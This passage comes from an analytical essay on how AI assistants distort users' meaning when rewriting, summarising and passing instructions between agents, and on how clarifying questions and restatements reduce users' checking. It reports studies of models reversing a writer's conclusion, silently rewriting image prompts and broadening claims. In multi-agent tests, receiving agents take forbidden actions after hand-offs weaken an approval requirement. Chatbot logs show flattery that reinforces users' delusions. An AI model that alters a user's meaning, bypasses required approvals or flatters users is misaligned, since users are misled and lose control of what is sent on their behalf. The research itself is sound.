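That figure is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. People also chose how much to rely on the model. Someone without a firm opinion may be more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 with the other 45 would avoid this problem but dilute any effect of heavy use.

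Heavy users of AI said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone. A user's satisfaction therefore isn't evidence that an assistant kept their meaning.

A second experiment makes a better comparison, between models' revisions and the writers' own. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays on self-driving cars and revised them after an expert commented. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku revise the same first drafts.

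One student concluded that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for them. When asked to revise for grammar, Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America won't be ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The revision reverses the student's comparison, so the comparison no longer supports the conclusion. It also removes "perhaps" and adds a condition.

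### What the measurements capture

Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to measure such changes across all the essays. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content, so the distance between two drafts' lists estimates how much the meaning has shifted. Without the expert's comments, GPT-5-mini shifted essays by 0.051 when asked to revise for grammar, 0.240 under a prompt labelled "minimal" and 0.361 when asked to expand on the ideas. Gemini shifted them by 0.039 for grammar and 0.347 for "minimal".

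The "minimal" label is misleading because the prompt in the paper's appendix, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," doesn't ask for small changes. Claude changed the essays' vocabulary more under this prompt than when asked for a general revision (0.570 against 0.476, on a scale where the students' own revisions scored about 0.2 to 0.3). The large shifts are good evidence that models change a lot of an essay when asked to rewrite it, but poor evidence that they ignore a request to change little.

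The expert's comments also make the grammar results harder to interpret, because they covered claims and evidence as well as wording. Including them roughly tripled the shift from grammar edits, as measured with a second embedding model, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. Some of that shift probably came from the models following the expert's advice.

Embeddings reflect a text's subject and style as well as its claims. Replacing ordinary words with formal synonyms can shift an essay's embedding a long way without changing the argument, while inserting "not" may hardly shift it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which 200 grams of butter becomes 800. The paper uses a separate comparison method for each of 52 kinds of document, and the one for recipes extracts and compares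 the ingredients, quantities and steps. General similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, captured at most 25% of the variation in the resulting scores. A small embedding shift after a grammar edit therefore doesn't show that the edit was harmless, as the student's reversed conclusion illustrates.

Changes of style can still alter meaning. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, models given the "minimal" prompt with comments cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. Some of those pronouns may have been part of hedges such as "I think", like the one in the tenant's remark about the agent.

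Abdulhai and colleagues also compared AI-generated and human reviews of the same papers at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They report in the abstract that the AI-generated scores were a full point higher, but the averages in their results are 4.43 for AI-generated reviews and 4.13 for human ones. The AI-generated reviews focused less on clarity and more on reproducibility. This comparison can't show that a model changed the reviewers' meaning, because nobody knows what those who used AI would have written themselves.

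### Hidden rewriting of image prompts

The student could have compared the edited essay with the draft, but people using image generators may never see the model's version of their words. When someone sent a prompt to DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API, GPT-4 rewrote it by default, usually adding detail, before passing it to the image model.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, tested the effect of prompt rewriting in December 2023. Participants had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image, with a bonus for the best fifth. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the older DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with rewriting, or to DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave prompts unchanged. They analysed results from 1,893 people, using image embeddings to measure similarity to the target.

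DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 by 0.0164 on this measure when GPT-4 was told to leave prompts alone, and by 0.0069 when GPT-4 rewrote them. Rewriting removed 58% of the gain from the better model (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added extraneous details or subtly changed what people had asked for.

The instruction to leave prompts alone didn't always work, so the experiment may understate the damage from rewriting. But the task was to copy a picture, so any invented detail was a mistake. Someone who types "a dog on a beach" with no particular dog in mind may welcome the added details. The total gain from DALL-E 3 was also modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

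Hidden rewriting may also make it harder for people to learn to write better prompts. When DALL-E 3 received people's prompts unchanged, about half of the gain from using it came from people writing better prompts for it, mostly by trial and error. If GPT-4 silently changes each attempt, a user can't tell whether her own wording or the model's produced the result.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms of the Nazi era, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. Many commentators blamed a hidden step that added requests for ethnic diversity to users' prompts. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He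 didn't say whether the system rewrote prompts, so his account doesn't establish how Gemini came to add something users hadn't asked for.

Prompt rewriting has remained a standard feature. According to OpenAI's 2025 developer documentation, the model that calls its image tool revises prompts automatically and returns the revised prompt with the image. Google's documentation for its Imagen models described a rewriter that was on by default, though developers could switch it off. The app's developer decides whether the user sees the new prompt.

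### Summaries and repeated rewriting

Even a single summary can lose a qualification. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to see whether claims had become broader, for example whether a finding about the patients in one study had become a statement about patients in general. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened claims in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. A model rewriting the tenant's letter could make the same mistake by changing "he ignored three of my emails in May" to "he ignores my emails".

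Once a rewrite drops something, later rewrites can't restore it unless the model goes back to the original. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) used a method from research on human culture. Each model receives the previous model's text and passes on its own version. They warned that biases too small to notice in one reply can grow along the chain.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate documents out of English and back up to 100 times. One news report originally described a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After two rounds through Thai, the slabs had only damaged the car, which was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten rounds, the report described a bus being fined. After 100, it described an explosion and a small car receiving $50,000 in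 compensation after hitting a rock.

Facts disappeared much faster in translation through Thai than through French. They also disappeared when the models rephrased English articles under instructions to preserve the full meaning, so translation isn't the only cause. These models had only seven to nine billion parameters. Few people would ask for 100 rewrites, so the second round is more relevant to ordinary use, and by then the amount the car's owner lost had already changed.

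Laban and colleagues tested larger models on documents such as accounts and recipes, pairing each edit with its reverse. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document.

| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Content intact after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
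| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Average of all 19 models | not given | about 50% |

The errors were few but severe, so someone who checked only the first result could easily have trusted the model with the rest. If every pair of edits had done as much harm as the first, Claude would have ended at about 55%. The damage grew more slowly than that, possibly because most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so edits were repeated and may have affected content they had already damaged. Newer models may do better, and so may models given easier tasks, such as tidying a letter instead of reorganising a ledger.

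### Instructions passed between agents

Many assistants now divide work among several agents, and each agent may see only what the previous one wrote. Suppose the tenant says, "Don't send this until my sister has read it." If the first agent writes "her sister may want to look at it" to the agent that handles email, the second agent has no reason to wait.

Some losses are omissions. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a coding agent saw only the instructions that a coordinating agent wrote for it. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the coordinator had a detail that the coding agent needed but did not pass it on. In one case it left out the name of the field that held a contract. The resulting program looked for the contract under three other names, so it never read the document it was supposed to review. Compliance-checking programs affected by such losses scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the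 other compliance-checking programs.

Information also gets lost when agents report back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that tried to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The agent didn't tell the coordinator, which kept sending it back to the same site.

A hand-off can also mention a requirement but weaken it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied invented office tasks in which an agent could act only after a condition was met. In one, a company needed a security review before it could share a summary with outsiders. A reviewing agent correctly reported that the approval was missing. The hand-off called the approval a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the next agent asked to send the summary. The table shows the results for five ways of writing the hand-off, with 48 trials each.

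| Hand-off | Requirement weakened or lost | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement stated in full | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal hand-off | 100% | 54.2% |
| Compressed | 100% | 83.3% |
| Aggressively compressed over several steps | 100% | 79.2% |

The damage from the light summaries did not show in the agents' actions. In another set of trials, leaving the next agent to sort out the approval weakened the requirement less often than repeated compression did (76.7% against 97.2%), but led to forbidden actions about twice as often (60.8% against 31.9%).

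Sun and colleagues told the receiving agent to treat the hand-off as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. Once a requirement had become a caveat, the agent had been all but told to go ahead, so the figures for forbidden actions don't show how often agents would take them in real offices. The damage to the hand-offs themselves is stronger evidence, though some prompts deliberately encouraged it, for example by stressing a deadline.

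### Safeguards for rewritten text

Carrying the original requirement forward has the strongest experimental support. Sun and colleagues took 64 hand-offs, most of them damaged, and restored statements of what was missing, who could approve it, that the action had to stop, and what to do meanwhile. The share of receiving agents that recognised the requirement rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop also reduced the rate to zero. Adding only the fact that approval was missing left it at 73.4%. A hand-off that mentions the tenant's sister therefore does little to prevent forbidden actions unless it also says to wait for her.

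The researchers restored a structured description rather than anyone's exact words, so this is only indirect evidence for quoting the user. If the first agent quotes her, it doesn't have to decide which parts of her sentence matter. Telling the receiving agent to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but it didn't repair the hand-off for any other agent that might use it.

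Limiting the edit also helps. In the essay experiments, asking for grammar corrections changed the texts far less than asking for a rewrite. Mohamed and colleagues found that telling the model not to add, omit or modify details preserved more facts than simply asking it to translate. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, also helped. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a rerun of an earlier experiment in which models passed on a rumour. The message drifted faster when the researchers removed an instruction to be accurate.

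However, asking for accuracy didn't stop the broad claims that Peters and Chin-Yee found. Unlike a translator, a summariser has to leave some details out, and asking for accuracy doesn't specify which. For the tenant's letter, a more useful instruction would be to cut only whole sentences and leave the others exactly as she wrote them. The result may be less elegant, but every remaining claim would keep her hedges and conditions.

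This limit would also make the changes easy to show, because marking the differences between two versions works best when there are few of them. After a full rewrite, nearly every line is marked, and readers have to compare the two texts themselves. None of these experiments tested whether people notice a changed meaning when the software highlights it. In the data-analysis study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, people often declared a task finished while mistakes remained, even though the tools displayed the assumptions behind them, so people would probably miss some highlighted changes too.

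Software can also check whether each of two texts entails the other. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) use this check in *Semantic Uncertainty* to decide whether two of a model's answers mean the same thing. If the original doesn't entail the rewrite, the model has added or strengthened something, as when "perhaps America is not ready" loses its "perhaps". If the rewrite doesn't entail the original, the model has dropped or weakened something. A shortened letter will nearly always fail this second check because shortening leaves things out. The assistant should therefore require a rewrite to pass only the first check, and use the second to list what it removed.

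How well this works depends on the model that does the checking. GPT-5.4 judged overall similarity poorly in Laban and colleagues' tests, but a panel of five models agreed with Sun and colleagues' checker in 93% of cases on whether a hand-off still treated the requirement as binding. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that asking about one claim at a time works better than asking whether two texts match. The panel and the checker agreed in only 65% of cases on who was responsible for the approval, so even narrow questions can be hard to score.

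An entailment check can also miss what a text only hints at, so the assistant should still show the tenant any sentence it deletes.

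## How questions and restatements affect the user

Showing the tenant what the assistant deleted helps only if she reads it critically. If the assistant has just asked her two sensible questions, she may feel that it knows what she wants and check its letter less carefully.

### Being understood and feeling understood

An assistant has understood the tenant if it knows what she wants well enough to write the right letter, and she feels understood if she believes it does. If an assistant shortens her letter perfectly but without comment, she may wonder whether it noticed the warning in her last sentence. Another assistant might please her by replying "You've been patient with him for months, and you deserve to be taken seriously", and then delete the warning.

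Feeling understood depends partly on things other than the reply. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies from other people did, but that labelling the replies as AI-written weakened this effect. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had chosen to talk to an AI experienced more empathy from it than people who got one against their choice, even though the AI's messages to the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much empathy they contained. The tenant's feeling that an assistant understands her is therefore weak evidence that it does.

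### Less checking after clarifying questions

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether clarifying questions change how people treat the answer that follows. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds for cycling or planning a night in New York. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions before each answer and answered the others straight away.

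Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could prefer to fit it themselves or have someone else do it. The researchers assembled each answer from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance. Each participant saw three answers, of which one was correct and the other two each broke one requirement. A faulty answer might match a participant's preference for fitting the lock herself, but mention that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive.

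Participants could find the mistake by comparing the answer with the requirements, which stayed on the screen. They could then accept the answer unchanged, or mark the parts they wanted changed and write a request.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty answers | 39% | 52% |
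| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Named the mistake in a request (faulty answers) | 38% | 30% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 40% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the two about naming and noticing mistakes. People also spent less time on correct answers after questions, so finding fewer mistakes doesn't fully explain the shorter review.

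Some of the extra acceptance is what good questions should achieve, because the assistant tailored its answers to people's replies. People who got no questions received options picked at random, so they had more reason to ask for changes. Requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% to 11% with questions. Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct answers and 13 points for faulty ones, so the questions made people more willing to accept both kinds without clearly making them worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

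The location of the mistakes gives better evidence of reduced checking. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty answer when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in the remaining part. They named the mistake in 23% and 37% of cases respectively. The 43% is close to the 39% among people who got no questions, so most of the increase in acceptance was in the parts the questions had covered. Yet the questions hadn't dealt with the requirements at all, since the assistant had asked who should fit the lock but not when it should be fitted.

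Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. Users may feel that part of the task is settled once they have answered a question about it and seen their reply reflected in the result. Or a paragraph that follows the user's own choice may simply look well considered. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the assistant always used the replies. In a follow-up, the assistant could ask questions and ignore the replies, or tailor the answer to a stored profile without asking anything.

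Participants were poor judges of how the questions affected them. Of those who had answered questions, 81% agreed that being asked made them trust the final answer more, but their ratings of trust in the assistant were not significantly higher than the other group's. About four in five participants overall said they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI. Yet in 24% of the cases where participants later said they had noticed the problem, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged.

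The scenarios were fixed and had no real consequences, and participants sent a request that the researchers had written. The tenant would probably remember the size of her own deposit better than an invented deadline for a lock. On the other hand, the mistakes were fairly visible. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error that contradicted a source. The experiment also did not test answers that contradicted what people had just told the assistant, which they might catch more easily.

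A question is worth less if it makes the user check the result less carefully, but often not by much. In the earlier calculation, asking the tenant whether she wanted trimmed wording or only the demand was worth 1.8 points. If the letter also has a 10% chance of giving the wrong sum, missing that error would subtract 6 points. If the question lowers her chance of catching it from 38% to 30%, the expected loss grows by 0.1 × 6 × 0.08, or about 0.05 points. If the assistant were filing a court claim and a missed error subtracted 100 points, the extra loss would be 0.8 points, nearly half the value of the question. The 38% and 30% come from the experiment, where the difference could be chance, and the other figures are invented.

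### Accepting a wrong account of oneself

A restatement also gives the user an account of her own wishes to check. Research on choice blindness gives some reason to doubt that she would notice a mistake in it, even though nobody knows her wishes better.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first described choice blindness in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and that 70% were still undetected at the end of the experiment. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports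 that the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in features such as certainty and emotion.

Other researchers have since found choice blindness many times, and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists findings on consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. The moral experiment is the closest to an assistant restating a user's view. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had people rate their agreement with moral statements, secretly reversed the wording of some statements, and then asked people to explain their ratings. Participants spotted between a third and a half of the reversals at the time. That is better than people do with strangers' faces, but many participants still defended the opposite of what they had said.

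*Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports changes in pupil size and behaviour suggesting that people notice some swaps without mentioning them. The tenant may therefore let a wrong restatement pass and still know what she meant. This makes little difference to the assistant, which gets a "yes" or no objection either way.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect by having fifty people compare pairs of AI answers and pick the better one in each. Each person then had to justify their choices, but four times the page showed the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants detected only 9% of these swaps. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which mentioned the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific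 and accurate information".

These people probably had weak preferences. They were judging unfamiliar text for money, and they agreed with the data set's judgements only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The page also hid the other answer, so they couldn't compare the two. A tenant who reads a restatement of her own letter cares more about it and can scroll up to her own words. The experiment shows how easily people can accept a false record of a choice, but it doesn't measure how often they would accept a wrong restatement.

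Wu also had 15 language models choose between two answers and explain their choice, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other answer. Nine of the models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some accepted it more often when they couldn't see their earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. These tests differed from the one with people, but they are another reason to suspect that simulated users object to mistakes that real people would let through.

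#### Preferences formed during the conversation

Sometimes the user accepts an account of what she wants because she had no settled preference beforehand. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people often form a preference when asked for it, so the answer depends on the question. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, many people chose a bet with a likely small win over one with a less likely large win, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Similarly, the tenant might say she wants a friendly letter when the assistant asks about tone, then choose the firmest of three drafts, and neither answer is obviously her true preference.

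Her answer can also affect what she wants afterwards. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that people tend to like an option more after choosing it and the rejected one less, though it notes that some researchers dispute this. A false record of someone's choice may have a similar effect. Wu cites experiments in which people who were told they had picked a face they had actually rejected tended to choose that face later, and in which reversing people's recorded political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. If the assistant tells the tenant that she wants to threaten legal action and she doesn't correct it, she may be more willing to make that threat a week later.

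Asking people for reasons can also change their preferences. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, in *Thinking Too Much* (1991), had students rate five strawberry jams. Ratings by students who simply tasted the jams agreed fairly well with those of food experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. Among students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler think that people look for reasons that are easy to put into words, and then adjust their preferences to match.

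Disagreeing with experts about jam isn't necessarily a mistake. But in a later experiment, Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Students who had to give reasons chose different kinds of poster from the others and were less satisfied with their choice some weeks later.

The reasons people give may not be the ones behind their choices, either. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as the main factor in whether they wanted an AI to help with an email, but urgency didn't predict their choices. The paper suggests they preferred explanations that sounded professional. If an assistant asks the tenant why she wants a shorter letter, she may say the landlord is busy when she is actually embarrassed by how angry the first draft sounds. If the assistant then writes for a busy reader, it may leave the angriest sentence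 in. Asking her to choose between two opening lines avoids this problem because she doesn't have to explain herself, though her choice still depends on which lines the assistant offers.

### Reflective listening in counselling

Counsellors deliberately restate what clients say in reflective listening, a technique that grew out of Carl Rogers's client-centred therapy in the 1940s. The counsellor puts what the client has said, and often the feeling behind it, into fresh words. Rogers came to dislike the usual name for this, "reflection of feelings". He explained in 1986 that he was trying to find out whether he had understood the client correctly, and suggested calling it "testing understandings". On this account, a reflection is a question, and a client who says "no, not quite" helps the counsellor correct a misunderstanding.

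Counsellors also use reflections to steer. In motivational interviewing, a method that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed to help people change habits such as heavy drinking, the counsellor pays particular attention to the client's own reasons for changing and reflects them back. The aim is for clients to hear themselves argue for change and to say more. An assistant can unintentionally steer users in the same way. If the tenant writes that she is tired of the dispute and wants her money, the assistant encourages her to give up if it restates only the tiredness and to fight if it restates only the wish for money.

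Paraphrasing has a clearer effect on whether people like the listener than on whether they feel understood. In *Active Listening in Peer Interviews* (Weger, Castle and Emmett, 2010), trained interviewers either paraphrased what students said or simply acknowledged it. Students liked interviewers more when they paraphrased, but didn't feel better understood or more satisfied with the conversation. In a 2014 experiment, Weger and other colleagues tested active listening that combined paraphrasing with questions and attentive body language. People felt more understood by these listeners than by those who gave advice or brief acknowledgements. The questions or the body language may explain the difference.

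Both experiments measured what speakers thought of the listener, so neither shows whether the listener understood them better. To understand a speaker better, a listener needs new information. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on how well people judge what others think and feel. Trying to imagine the other person's point of view didn't make people more accurate, but talking to that person did. A paraphrase can bring in new information only if the speaker corrects it or adds to it. An assistant that says "It sounds as though you're frustrated with him" and then writes the letter without waiting for a reply has imitated reflective listening without learning anything new.

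### Reflective summaries in the logs of delusional conversations

A chatbot that repeatedly restates a user's ideas with approval may do more than build rapport. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, or whose families did. They defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behavior and had a language model apply them to every message.

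On average, 36.3% of the chatbot's messages to each participant were coded as containing reflective summaries, which restate what the user has said to show that the chatbot has understood. The paper calls this the most common kind of sycophancy, but its figures are higher for two other kinds, encouragement or praise (65%) and claims that the user or their ideas had grand significance (37.5%).

Moore and colleagues also noticed chatbots rephrasing a user's idea, extending it, and telling the user it had enormous implications. When one user mentioned the idea that an AI's inability to feel stillness might rule out sentience, the chatbot called it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". The 36.3% doesn't measure this combination, because the code for reflective summaries excludes restatements that add new content or greatly extend what the user said. It also excludes summaries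 the user requested and repetitions of a single phrase.

The figure is uncertain even for plain summaries. The researchers had people check a sample of the model's decisions, and for this code, a majority of the checkers agreed with only three of the model's nine flags. If that rate held for all the logs, the true share would be about 12%, though nine messages are far too few to tell. In one disputed case, the researchers later thought the model might have been right.

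We also can't tell from the logs whether summaries harmed anyone. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. There was no comparison group, so we don't know whether chatbots summarise less in harmless conversations. Long, confused messages may also prompt more summaries. Moore and colleagues make no causal claim and call for research that could test one.

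Even so, the examples show how a faithful restatement can mislead. After one user described a magnetic energy system, the chatbot replied that the user had "essentially outlined a system" that stores energy in a stable plasma arc. If that is what the user meant, the reply passes the earlier test for distortion. But the chatbot described the idea in engineering terms without saying whether it could work, and the user may take this for agreement. The assistant can prevent this by giving its view straight after the summary, for instance by writing "Your idea is to store the energy in a plasma arc. I don't think that can work, because the arc would lose its energy almost at once."

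Most of the identifiable conversations were with GPT-4o, now an old model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations with a simulated user. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, on a measure that covered flattery, escalation, bad advice and reinforcing delusions. ChatGPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely disagreed. The study didn't count restatements, so we can't tell from it whether the newer model used them differently.

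### Helping users notice mistakes

An assistant can word its interpretation tentatively. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been chance. By analogy, "I read your last sentence as a warning, but I'm not sure" may work better than "This could be a warning". But the experiment concerned medical facts, and people may respond differently when an AI is unsure what they meant. If an assistant hedged every restatement, users would also learn to ignore the hedges.

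Users should also be able to reject a restatement without awkwardness. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers secretly altered people's answers on a questionnaire and then discussed the answers with them. People could easily change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected 61% of the alterations. Most who made corrections didn't suspect tampering and said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Still, 72% of participants accepted at least one altered answer. The study didn't test a harder way to make corrections, so it doesn't show how much the ease helped.

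People seem to readily blame themselves for a mistake in the record. A tenant who sees "You want to threaten legal action" may conclude that she expressed herself badly and leave the restatement uncorrected. Saying "I may have misread this" puts the blame on the assistant instead. Quoting her sentence beside the restatement would also help, since choice blindness experiments depend on hiding the original choice. But quotation isn't enough by itself. People in Zheng and colleagues' experiment accepted many answers that broke the requirements, even though the requirements were on the screen throughout.

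A general warning to be careful may achieve little. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. These people were already sceptical, so the paper proposes showing users afterwards which source had influenced them, but doesn't test this.

Researchers have had more success with designs that make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several, such as having people make their own decision before seeing the AI's. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues found that people judged flawed arguments better when an AI asked a question about the reasoning than when it explained the flaw.

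Zheng and colleagues similarly propose that, after clarifying questions, the assistant ask the user to compare the result with her original requirements, but they didn't test this either. The wording would matter, because "Does this look right?" is easy to answer with another quick yes. A question such as "The letter says he owes you £900 and that you left on 3 May. Are both correct?" gives the tenant two facts to check. Even that may not be worth the effort for a four-line letter, but it makes sense before the assistant sends a claim to a court.

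Their other suggestion takes no effort from the user. The assistant can check the parts of the task it has asked about against the original request with extra care, because the user is likely to check them less. If it has asked the tenant whether to keep her last sentence, it should reread the rest of that paragraph too, where her draft gave the landlord's deadline or the sum he owes.
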